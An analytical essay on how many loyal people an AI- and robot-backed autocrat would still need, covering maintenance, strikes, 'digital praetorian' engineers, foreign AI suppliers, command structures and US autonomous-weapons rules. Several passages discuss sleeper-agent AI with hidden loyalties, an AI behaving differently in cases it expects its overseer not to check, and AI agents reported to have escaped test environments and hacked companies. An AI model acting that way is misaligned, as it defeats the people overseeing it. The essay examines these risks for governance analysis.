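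Even if production grew rapidly, building enough robots would take years. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. This fits Lee's estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion useful robots. It fits Cotra's figure of ten years only if 10 million robots, plus more specialised machines, are enough. Durability matters even more, because if each robot had to be replaced after a week, only about 98,000 would be working at the end of the tenth year.

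Wear also matters for the estimate, cited by Forethought, that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with mass production. Suppose a robot works for a week and then needs four hours from a technician who earns $20 an hour. The technician's wages add 48 cents per hour of robot work, which is a small fraction of $18 but about half of $1. Filling the invented country's 44,000 police posts with robots would require about 5,100 technicians. An hourly cost below $1 therefore depends on robots being durable or being repaired by other robots, which Lee doubts.

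### The last one percent

Cotra would like to know when machines could manage with a few thousand people, or even a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. Lee agrees that such a society could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would need millions of people, perhaps tens or hundreds of millions.

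They differ because Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and people to do the rest on site, such as climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a floor to connect a cable. A mine in Chile that needs a person for one task in a hundred would still need someone there to do it.

Suppose the invented country has 20,000 mines, substations, pumping stations and similar sites, and each needs 15 minutes of human work a day. That is about 1,000 full-time jobs. If every site needs somebody present at all times in case something breaks, the country needs 100,000 workers, who spend almost the whole day waiting. If one person can cover ten neighbouring sites, it needs 10,000. The number of workers depends less on how much work is left than on how long each site can go without attention. A ruler could reduce the number by building spare capacity, so that a broken pump could be left for days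 before it was repaired.

Skill could be harder to transfer than labour. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because it is so valuable, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer seems strong for chip factories but weaker for the many minor suppliers further up the supply chain, where, as Collier suggests, there may be less incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work, so her case depends on robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs quickly.

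Plans for industry on the Moon, where every worker is expensive, suggest which work machines would take over last. One plan, which Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, has six generations of manufacturing. It starts with gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, then adds plastics and rubber, and makes all its electronics locally only in the last generation. According to the plan, the whole process could take just a few decades. Until then, the lunar factories would rely on chips from Earth, much as a ruler would rely on chips from abroad.

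Chips are small and light, however, so he could store several years' supply in a warehouse, but he can't stockpile repairs. Over a few years, the hardest people to replace would probably be the mechanics who fix unusual faults in awkward places, including faults in the robots that repair other robots. Over several decades, he would also have to replace the specialists who make chips and chipmaking machines.

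## Which of the needed workers have to be loyal

The number of workers a ruler needs is a poor guide to how many he has to trust. A mechanic who hates him may repair his robots as well as one who admires him. The number he has to trust depends more on how quickly he could replace each worker and whether he would notice bad work.

### Motives and replacements

Some of the needed workers are willing supporters, who believe in the ruler or expect to lose a great deal if he falls. Some work only for pay or out of fear. Others do not know what their work serves, such as a programmer who improves a camera system that she thinks will manage traffic. Some workers are also irreplaceable, because the apparatus would fail before anyone else learned their jobs. This depends on their position rather than their motive, so they can come from any of these groups.

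The ruler depends mainly on the people he cannot replace in time. Workers who obey out of fear do so only while somebody threatens them, so the ruler depends on whoever makes the threats. Hume made this point about the praetorian guards.

Workers who do not know what their work is used for do not have to be persuaded to do it, but they may all find out on the same day. If a newspaper revealed that traffic cameras were being used to identify protesters, a hundred programmers might resign within a week, and replacing them all would be much harder than replacing one. People far from the violence will probably stay unaware the longest. A company that makes camera lenses may never learn who uses them, while people who clean riot robots can guess how the robots were used.

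### An operator, a mechanic and an engineer

Three jobs in the invented country show how differently this can work out. The entries in the table are rough assumptions.

| | Power plant operator | Drone mechanic | Model engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a walkout by all of them would hurt | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Months |
| Time to train a replacement | A year | Three months | Several years |
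| When the ruler would notice bad work | Almost at once | When machines fail | Perhaps never |

Operators seem to have the most power, because a station can shut down soon after they leave the control room. In the small gas-fired station that supplies the apparatus, 30 of the 60 employees are operators, who fill six round-the-clock posts. In an emergency, 12 operators could run the station on 12-hour shifts, so at least 19 of the 30 would have to strike to shut it down. If each operator decided by tossing a coin, the chance of at least 19 striking would be about 10 percent. But operators talk to each other, and a shared grievance could lead all 30 to strike.

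Operators on the public grid also have a reason to stay at work whatever they think of the ruler, since a strike would cut off power to homes and hospitals. If a ruler built his own station to avoid depending on 40,000 electricity workers, its 30 operators would not have that reason, because they could shut down the apparatus without harming their neighbours.

A single mechanic has almost no power. But suppose all 4,870 mechanics went on strike together and the ruler needed three months to train replacements. If each machine broke down once per 1,000 working hours on average, only about 11,200 of the 100,000 would still be working when the replacements arrived. If each broke down once per 10,000 hours, about 80,300 would still be working. Whether the mechanics as a group have to be loyal therefore depends on how reliable the machines are and on who would train the replacements, since most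 of the people who know the job would be on strike.

The model engineer retrains and adjusts the AI that decides whom to watch. If she resigned, the system would at first run much as before. Her power comes from what she can do while employed. A mechanic can leave a bolt loose, but the damage shows up one robot at a time. An engineer who slightly changes how the system scores people can affect the whole country without breaking anything. The ruler would not know he needed to replace her, so even with a replacement ready, he would still depend on her loyalty.

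### Coercing the people who service the machines

Even a robot that chooses its own targets needs someone to fuel, load and launch it. In the forum debate about killer robots, the commenter who estimated the workforce at 1 in 200 suggested that a tyrant who already had the robots could use them to coerce the maintenance and logistics staff. A critic objected that the technicians would have to switch on the very drones that were supposed to shoot them. The tyrant could threaten them with drones from the next base, but the critic argued that this would start a civil war within his own forces and saw no reason why it would work better with drones than with rifles.

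The commenter's best answer was that coercion could spread in stages, with a small group operating a few machines, using them to force a larger group to operate more, and so on. The arithmetic supports this more than one might expect. The invented country has one technician for about every 20 machines, and only about 1,150 technicians are at work at any moment. Sixty willing technicians could therefore maintain enough machines to put one beside each of the others on shift. At 100 machines per operator, directing those machines would take another 60 people. In principle, about 120 willing people could use the machines to guard more than 4,800 technicians.

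This also explains why drones might work better than rifles. Each rifle needs a guard willing to use it, while one operator could direct 100 machines. The critic is right that coercion cannot start without willing people, but it could need only a few.

Still, the 120 would have to act before the other technicians disabled the machines, and their control would end when a shift went home. They would also have trouble judging the work, because a machine can check that a mechanic is at her bench, but only another mechanic or a very good inspection system can tell whether she tightened the right bolt. Fear is most useful for jobs where bad work is obvious. It would probably keep a power station running, but it is a poor way to get honest work from a model engineer.

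Technicians may not need much coercion. The commenter suggested that a tyrant could recruit them for a cause they believed in, then become oppressive in small steps. By the time they objected, each might wrongly assume that the others still supported the tyrant.

### Strikes that worked and strikes that failed

In March 1920 mutinous troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of the German government. Millions of workers went on strike, the city lost most of its public services, and many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days. His troops had been enough to seize the capital, but to govern it he also needed the cooperation of civil servants and public service workers.

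A smaller group of workers was decisive in Northern Ireland in May 1974, when Protestant loyalists struck against a government that shared power with Catholic nationalists. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and the army lacked the specialists to run the stations. The government collapsed after two weeks. Armed loyalists also helped the strike by keeping many people from going to work, and British ministers were reluctant to use force against the strikers.

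Strikes by oil workers had opposite results in Iran and Venezuela. In Iran in late 1978, strikers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The shah left the country in January, and the army declared itself neutral in February. In Venezuela, managers and skilled workers at the state oil company began a strike in December 2002 that cut output to a small fraction of normal. President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, nearly half the company's workforce, and restored much of the production within months. The company lost a lot of expertise, but Chávez stayed in office. He still had an army that obeyed him and enough employees who were willing to work.

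In Poland, even a huge organised workforce could not defeat a government with obedient police and soldiers. The independent trade union Solidarity had nearly 10 million members when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981. His government interned thousands of activists and put important workplaces under military discipline. Police killed nine miners at the Wujek colliery, and the last big strikes ended before the new year.

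East Germany's leaders could not count on such obedience eight years later. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) reports that party leader Erich Honecker and Stasi chief Erich Mielke ordered mass arrests on 8 October 1989. Local Stasi offices ignored the order, although the Stasi was the largest secret police in the world relative to population.

These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so they cannot show how often strikes succeed. They suggest that the number of strikers matters less than whether the ruler can replace them in time or force them back to work. Armed machines would mainly help the ruler force them back, making an outcome like Poland's more likely and one like East Germany's less likely. But they would also make the ruler more dependent on electricity and repairs, and a robot that can threaten a power station's operators cannot necessarily do their work.

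A union can turn thousands of individually replaceable workers into a group that the ruler cannot replace. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay from Georgetown University, argues that AI could make it harder for workers to organise by replacing human company and deepening social divisions. If so, AI could reduce the number of workers whose loyalty matters even without doing any of their work.

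### Loyal fools and capable traitors

A ruler wants the people he has to trust to be both loyal and capable. Gunitsky quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought such rulers preferred "crackpots and fools" because their mediocrity guaranteed their loyalty. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave a more exact reason in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A capable adviser, or vizier, is better at judging which challengers are likely to win, so he knows when treason would benefit him.

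Suppose that one challenger in five is strong enough to win with the vizier's help. Loyalty is worth 2 to the vizier, successful treason 10, and failed treason −10. If he cannot tell strong challengers from weak ones, treason is worth an expected 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so he never betrays the ruler. Now suppose he judges challengers correctly nine times in ten. When he thinks one is strong, he is right 69 percent of the time, because weak challengers are more common and he mistakes some of them for strong ones. Treason is then worth about 3.8, which is more than loyalty, so he changes sides. With these payoffs, a vizier will betray the ruler for a challenger he thinks is strong if his judgement is right more than about 86 percent of the time.

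In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model" and warns that such models are often impractical for precise estimates. The model also leaves out what the vizier could do if the ruler fell without his help. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) considers such alternatives in a model where a subordinate's chosen level of loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival.

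Dragu and Gieczewski's model allows a calculation of how much these alternatives matter. A ruler gives his security chief a budget, B. The chief spends part of it, S, on protecting him and pockets the rest. The ruler survives with probability α × S, where α is the chief's competence. If the ruler falls, the chief loses a share γ of what he took. The chief's best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero if this is negative.

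With a budget of 0.8 and a fully competent chief (α = 1), the results are:

| Share of his gains the chief loses if the ruler falls (γ) | Spent on protection (S) | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.40 | 40 percent |
| 80 percent | 0.275 | 27.5 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.067 | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 0 | 0 |

In the model, even a chief who would lose everything steals half the budget, because without stolen money he would have nothing to protect. A chief who could keep half of his gains makes no effort. The model concerns theft rather than sabotage, but the same reasoning should apply to engineers, because a good engineer's most valuable possession is her skill, which she can sell to the next government or take abroad.

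Dragu and Gieczewski also find that where corruption is worse, rulers may spend more on security and get less of it. A security payroll can therefore list far more people than would act when the ruler needed them.

### Monitoring subordinates or replacing them

AI might free rulers from having to choose between loyalty and competence. In *The AI Autocrat*, a Foreign Affairs article, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) discuss how AI both strengthens and endangers dictators. According to Gunitsky's summary of their argument, a ruler can avoid the choice by using AI to monitor his subordinates more closely or by replacing them with machines.

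Their main example of monitoring is China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. The officials could resist it presumably because the state still needed them. Corruption is also easier to detect than disloyalty, since a bribe may show up in property or bank records and a private opinion does not.

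*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) takes the danger to officials more seriously. Civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what officials think or do. States are now collecting more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records that were once kept in separate systems. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can therefore identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials on a large scale, and that the laws protecting officials need updating.

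If Nagawa is right, many officials whom a ruler previously had to trust would work out of fear once they were monitored. As with the machine operators, monitoring should work better against individuals than against a whole department that slows down together. The dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would apply to officials too, because if the ruler set the threshold low enough to catch most of the disloyal ones, he would also punish some loyal ones. Someone also still has to act on what the system finds, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that the people who carry out the coercion can still shirk, defect or disobey.

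Replacement would solve these problems if it worked. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, said in 2024 that a significant proportion of its presenters did not exist, according to Techdirt's *Editor in Chief of RT, Russia’s Main Propaganda Network* (2024). She was pleased that artificial presenters need no salary and that the police will not search their homes. They also cannot protest on air. But staff other than presenters can disrupt a broadcast too. Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign in March 2022. Artificial presenters would prevent this kind of protest because they need no studio, but an editor may still be able to change the script.

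Governments have more ambitious plans. Gunitsky reports that in 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, perhaps slightly more. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its federal government operations within two years. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) calls the Emirati plan reckless and cites a Dutch system that wrongly accused roughly 35,000 people.

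Halving the number of officials would not halve the number the ruler must trust. The easiest jobs to automate are probably routine clerical ones, whose holders he could already replace individually. Together, though, these clerks can obstruct him. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), an essay on the Trump administration's attempt to reshape the American civil service, argues that the number and continuity of civil servants slow political change. If AI replaced them widely, a president could almost instantly change how the government behaved. A dictator could do the same, provided the software did what he wanted.

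### The digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier think a ruler who replaces many unreliable people with AI will, for the foreseeable future, still need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain the systems. He would depend on a much smaller group, but understand them even less, because their work is too technical for him to judge. These engineers are the "digital praetorians", named after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned the throne.

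The engineers can influence what the ruler sees, which threats the system flags and whom the police arrest. Gunitsky and Schneier give the example of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary leader who sent his troops towards Moscow in 2023. President Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would instead rely on software that sorted intercepted messages, camera feeds and regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay warnings by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at the critical moment.

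Egorov and Sonin's reasoning makes the danger look worse. Engineers who run the surveillance system can see how strong a challenger is before the ruler does. Their job gives them the good judgement that makes a vizier dangerous, even if they know little about politics. The ruler cannot use the traditional remedy of hiring fools, because fools could not keep the system working.

Gunitsky cites Russia's treatment of IT specialists as evidence that regimes recognise this dependence. Many of these specialists began to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The government deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it gave IT workers waivers. Similarly, in the vizier example, the vizier who is right nine times in ten would stay loyal if the value of loyalty were raised from 2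 to 5.

However, Russia also needed programmers for its banks, companies and war, so it would have had reason to keep them even if none could threaten the president. The policy is good evidence that skilled people with opportunities abroad can get favours from a dictator, but only weak evidence that he fears their betrayal.

The number of digital praetorians is uncertain. Gunitsky says a system needs only a few engineers, but the regime cannot know in advance which ones and cannot train replacements quickly, so it has to keep the whole pool of talent. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post about how technology changes war, speculates that the most effective countries will have tens or hundreds of powerful technology leaders who motivate a "4-5 digit number" of AI engineers (1,000 to 99,999). This guess is about competition between countries, and a ruler who only wanted to control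 his own population might need far fewer.

The ruler would also have reason to keep the group of engineers small. If each engineer independently had a 5 percent chance of betraying him, the chance of at least one traitor would be 64 percent among 20 engineers but only 19 percent among four. Yet each of the four would be harder to replace and would have fewer colleagues able to check the work. A second team to check the first would make betrayal harder to hide, but it would add people he had to trust.

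The comparison with Rome is imperfect because the praetorians were themselves armed. Engineers who can only cut off the ruler's information need an ally with an armed force. If they also control the software in his armed machines, they may not need an ally.

### Foreign suppliers

Many of the digital praetorians may not be the ruler's subjects. Gunitsky points out that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. OpenAI is helping to build the Emirates' main AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, and will operate it with the software company Oracle. The country's plans will therefore depend partly on American companies that must obey American law.

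Such access can end quickly. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, as Schneier wrote in The Guardian. The company had no way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone. According to Gunitsky, the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company restored access when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on these models would have lost them for more than two weeks.

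Foreigners can also make good guards, because they usually have no local faction to support. The Byzantine emperors used the Varangian Guard, and Gunitsky reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American businessman's company half a billion dollars in 2011 to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Palace mercenaries depend on the ruler for their pay and perhaps their lives, whereas a large AI company has many other customers and would lose little if he fell. In Dragu and Gieczewski's terms, the company's γ is therefore close to zero.

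A ruler could avoid a sudden cut-off by running a downloadable model on his own computers. He would then need his own engineers to maintain it, and the model might be less capable. Renting a model means he has to trust fewer people in his own country, but it lets a foreign government stop his machines.

### If the AI maintained itself

Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. Such systems could presumably retrain themselves, repair their own software and check one another for errors, which would remove the need for the engineers on whom the praetorian argument depends. AI already does much of the programming that such engineers used to do, so this objection deserves more than a brief mention.

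If software can do the engineers' work, they can no longer stop the apparatus by resigning or make the ruler bid for their services. Mechanics and power plant operators would keep their leverage until robots could do their jobs too.

Betrayal is harder to rule out. The ruler was vulnerable to his engineers because he could not judge their work, and he would be no better at judging an AI's. He could ask a second AI to audit the first, but if the same people had built both, they could have given both the kind of secret loyalty that Forethought describes, and might still be able to betray him years after they had left.

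Auditors from rival suppliers would reduce this risk, since a conspiracy would need people in more than one company. If two AI systems disagreed, the ruler would still need some way to decide between them, and he might have to ask an engineer.

The transition could also be dangerous for him. He would need his engineers to build and test the system that made them unnecessary, and their leverage would be greatest just before it was ready. They would have the same reason to hold back as coup supporters who expect AI to replace them.

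## How few people can hold command

Even an AI that maintains itself needs somebody to tell it what to do. One person might be enough for a seizure of power that lasts a few days, but it is less clear that one person could command a state for years. The machines have to recognise the commander's authority, and the commander also needs enough time to make decisions and an accurate picture of the country.

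Authority requires the fewest people. Human soldiers obey a general partly because each expects the others to obey him, as Hume noticed of the praetorian guards. A machine obeys whoever its software identifies as its commander, regardless of what other machines do, so one person can have authority over 100,000 machines as easily as over ten. But anyone who can change the software's record of who is in charge, such as the digital praetorians, shares that authority.

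### Span of control

One person can directly supervise only a limited number of subordinates. This number is called the span of control, and it is the reason large organisations have layers of managers. At 100 machines per operator, the invented country employs 5,000 operators. If each manager can supervise ten people, the operators need 500 managers, those managers need 50 above them, and those 50 need five, who report to the ruler. The earlier totals left out these 555 managers. A span of 20 would reduce their number to 263.

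AI could replace the managers and operators, but the ruler would still have limited time to make decisions. On an ordinary day, each of the 100,000 machines needs help about once every ten hours, which produces 240,000 requests. During unrest, when each machine needs help after an hour, there would be about 2.3 million requests a day. If one request in 100 has to be decided at the top, each decision takes five minutes, and everyone at the top works ten hours a day, the decisions would occupy about 20 people on an ordinary day and about 190 during unrest.

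| | One person | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions they can make in a day | 120 | 1,200 |
| Share they must delegate on an ordinary day, when 2,400 reach the top | 95 percent | 50 percent |
| Share they must delegate during unrest, when 23,000 reach the top | 99.5 percent | 95 percent |

A ruler who delegated none of these decisions would need 20 people at the top on an ordinary day and about 190 during unrest. The figures for ten people also assume that each decides alone. If they discussed every case together, they would make no more decisions than one person.

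A ruler could spend less time on each decision. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a report that Maven, the American military's targeting software, let a person go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. At 20 seconds per decision, one person could approve 1,800 a day, three quarters of the ordinary load, but he would hardly be judging them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September made a similar point about the military.

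A ruler saves far more time by setting general rules than by deciding cases quickly. He could set the threshold for flagging suspects in an afternoon, even though that choice could determine whether 5,000 or 500,000 innocent people are flagged. One person can therefore make the most important decisions, provided he knows which ones they are.

### Does a ruler who delegates nearly everything still rule?

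Presidents and kings have always delegated nearly all decisions, so a ruler can delegate to an AI without necessarily losing control. If power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, he keeps it as long as the AI's decisions would change when he wanted them to. He therefore has to notice when the AI departs from his wishes and be able to correct it.

He could spend his day checking a random sample of 120 of the 240,000 responses to the machines' requests. If the AI departed from his wishes in one case in 100, he would find at least one example on 70 percent of days. If it did so in one case in 10,000, there would be 24 such cases a day, but he would find one only about every 83 days. That may be good enough for routine policing, but it is much too slow if the 24 cases concern who is allowed near the palace. An AI that could tell which cases he would check could behave differently in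 the others.

Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist quoted by Small Wars Journal, says that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. A ruler who leaves nearly everything to AI is therefore partly governed by choices its developers made, perhaps years earlier.

The legal scholar Scott Veitch goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), arguing that states which build autonomous AI into their basic functions become unable to govern it, and that authoritarian states are no exception. This seems too strong if the ruler can switch the AI off, but he can safely do that only if something else can do its work. If he has dismissed his human police, switching off the machines leaves him with no force, so he may have to tolerate an AI that follows his wishes only approximately. A human reserve would give him more control over the AI, but it would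 also add to the staff.

### Loyalty without reward or punishment

Rulers traditionally keep subordinates loyal with rewards and threats. Veitch argues that neither works on AI. A state can't imprison or frighten an AI agent as it can a disloyal officer, and the agent might also copy itself or move abroad. The agent also doesn't feel the honour or devotion to a cause that authoritarian states cultivate in people. Veitch concludes that machine loyalty is "no loyalty at all" in human terms, and that AI will make these states less secure in the long run.

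One reply is that a ruler needs loyal behaviour, whatever produces it. Developers can train AI to follow instructions without frightening it, and can retrain or replace it if it misbehaves. The singular loyalty that Forethought describes would work this way. Forethought also mentions experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

The sleeper agents suggest that training can produce a lasting disposition, which is what the ruler wants, but also that somebody else could give his machines a different loyalty that ordinary tests might not reveal. Veitch is probably wrong that a ruler can't obtain loyalty from machines, but right that he loses something when he can't punish them. A threat can restrain an officer even when the ruler doesn't know his private opinions, whereas training protects the ruler only if it worked, and he may not be able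 to tell whether it did.

Events in 2026 give him reason to worry. The AI agents that Steckler mentions, which escaped their test environments and hacked companies, came from developers with far more expertise than most rulers could hire. These incidents show that instructing an AI is not enough to ensure that it does what people intended, though they do not show how often an AI in charge of weapons would disobey its commander. The American military has decided to accept some risk of this kind. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment".

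If every machine runs the same model, disloyalty, like a software fault, could affect them all at once. A ruler can probably cope if 1 percent of 100,000 soldiers are disloyal, but a 1 percent chance that the shared model is disloyal is a 1 percent chance of losing the whole force.

### Illness, death and quarrels

When Joseph Stalin had a stroke in March 1953, his guards were afraid to enter his room without orders, and he lay there for hours before anyone found him. He died a few days later. By the end of the year, his successors had arrested and executed Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services. The Soviet state survived because the party, the army and the ministries were full of people who could carry on. A state with one commander and no other officials would have no such people.

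Suppose each leader of the invented country is too ill or too far away to command on 5 percent of days, independently of the others. The table compares four ways to arrange authority over the machines.

| Who can give a valid order | Time per year when nobody can | People needed to misuse the machines | People needed to block all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 18 days | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three people | 1 hour | 1 | 3 |
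| Any two of three people together | 2.6 days | 2 | 2 |
| All three people together | 52 days | 3 | 1 |

To keep command continuous, a ruler needs deputies who can act without him, but they could also act against him. If he requires all three people to approve every order, none of them can misuse the machines alone, but any of them can stop the state from acting by refusing or falling ill.

A confused ruler could be worse than an absent one. If he developed dementia, perfectly loyal machines would still carry out his orders, and in a tiny group there might be nobody who could safely declare him unfit. He could tell the machines in advance to ignore unreasonable orders, but whoever defined "unreasonable" would gain a good deal of power over him.

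A ruler with a 2 percent chance of dying each year has a 33 percent chance of dying within 20 years, and the true risk rises with age. What the machines do after his death affects his safety while he is alive:

- If they stop, his opponents can disarm the whole state by killing one man.
- If they obey a named heir, the heir gains from his death. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.
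- If they keep following his last orders, killing him achieves much less, but nobody can correct them as the country changes.

He could also leave the succession open, which would remove the heir's motive but give his allies a reason to prepare for a fight.

Robot guards would protect a ruler from the old danger of guards who want the throne. But he would still have relatives, and probably doctors and cooks, who could get close to him. An assassin who did not want to replace him would not need to control the robots.

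In an ordinary junta, a general who loses an argument still has his troops, so the others have some reason to compromise. If the force instead consists of machines that all obey whoever wins, the loser may be left with nothing, so each member has a reason to strike first. Larger groups also have more relationships that can go wrong, since four people form six pairs and ten form 45. Two people who must agree on every order may reach a deadlock, and among three people any two can combine against the third.

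### A false picture of the country

A ruler at the top of the 555 managers would miss much of the bad news, because an operator's report passes from person to person four times before it reaches him. If each person passes on 80 percent of the bad news, he hears only 41 percent of it. An AI that read the operators' reports directly could avoid most of this loss, so a ruler with few subordinates might be better informed.

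Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect AI to do the opposite. Democratic governments learn from elections, opposition parties and a free press when their policies are failing, though not always clearly. Autocrats suppress these signals and depend on statistics, which officials manipulate. In China's campaign against rural poverty, some officials improved the figures by moving people from their homes into city apartments, but those people then fell back into poverty. An AI that relied on such figures would have rated the campaign a success.

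Farrell and his co-authors also worry that a leader's prejudices will shape what the AI looks for and how it interprets the results, and that it will then present them to him as apparently objective findings. Suppose two towns in the invented country have equally many dissidents, but last year the police happened to arrest 60 in one and 40 in the other. The AI divides 100 officers between the towns in the same proportion, and each officer makes one arrest. This year's figures are again 60 and 40, which seems to confirm that the first town is more disloyal. The false difference could last indefinitely, and it would grow if the AI concentrated officers even more heavily in the town with more arrests.

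In a democracy, people in the first town could protest against such a bias and might get it corrected, but in an autocracy their protest would look like further evidence of disloyalty. Censorship creates a similar problem. Farrell and colleagues cite speculation in a 2013 study that China was slow to delete online complaints because they contained useful information. An AI that deleted every complaint immediately would hide the ruler's mistakes from him. He could have it count the complaints first, but people who expected deletion or punishment would eventually stop complaining.

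The 2022 essay mainly considers systems that learn to make narrow predictions from past data. The AI of 2026 can also read thousands of conflicting reports and flag a province's figures that look invented. This should help a good deal against lying officials, but much less against a population that has learned to hide its opinions.

It also depends on whether the ruler wants to hear the truth. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus describes a Princeton study which found that flattering chatbots can leave users with beliefs far from reality. A ruler may prefer an AI system that agrees with him, just as he might prefer such a human adviser. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this happens with people. In the model, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power more dangerous for him. He then values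 loyalty over competence, makes more mistakes, and ends up in what the paper calls an "informational bubble". AI could break this cycle by being both loyal and competent, but not if the ruler retrained it whenever it contradicted him.

Bad information does more damage when a system acts on it quickly. On the first day of the American war with Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, cited by Small Wars Journal, argued that Maven had selected the school because of old data. The building had once been part of a military compound but was separated from it by 2016. Baker said that people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Anyone living nearby would have known it was a school. A ruler who replaced his local officials with machines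 would also lose this kind of local knowledge.

### Rules that divide command

Laws can require more people in command than the technology does. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Either orders would go through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or several senior officials would have to approve them, possibly with judges able to veto them.

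Suppose a coup in the invented country takes 20,000 machines and no officer may direct more than 5,000. A plotting officer would then need at least three others. But this limit would not restrain a head of state who could give orders to every officer, unless the officers could refuse or he needed someone else's approval. If he could appoint and dismiss the people who approved his orders, he would choose people who agreed with him. Their independence from him therefore matters more than how many of them there are.

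Another proposal is to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the whole force. If each of three companies had an independent 5 percent chance of supplying disloyal systems, buying from all three instead of one would raise the chance that some of the force was disloyal from 5 to 14 percent, but would cut the chance that all of it was from 5 percent to about 1 in 8,000.

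Having several providers can also make command less divided. A sole supplier's refusal to support an illegal military use is a serious obstacle, but a government with three suppliers can turn to the other two. This is a real possibility, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over contract terms in February 2026. In June, Basumallik and colleagues report, a presidential memorandum ordered officials to make it possible to adopt the best models quickly "from multiple vendors". The order was about speed, and several providers would protect against a coup only if their systems checked one another and the government could not drop whichever one objected.

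Forethought also wants military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, and suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Some steps towards a coup may be legal, so obeying the law is not enough. But very cautious rules would make the AI less useful, which would give a leader a good excuse to remove the rules.

### What American rules require

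The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Basumallik and colleagues, this means that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. Three senior officials normally have to approve a weapon before development, and three must approve it again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

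Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify congressional committees within 30 days of granting such a waiver and to give its reasons. This could expose a gradual weakening of the rules, but the notice might not be due until weeks after a coup was over.

A draft of the 2027 act would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee wants operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would have to comply with the law of armed conflict and keep records of how they selected targets. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch nuclear weapons. The draft would also ban using AI to monitor, profile or target individuals in the United States, according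 to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

These provisions were not yet law in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the version the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticised the earlier House draft for not strengthening human oversight.

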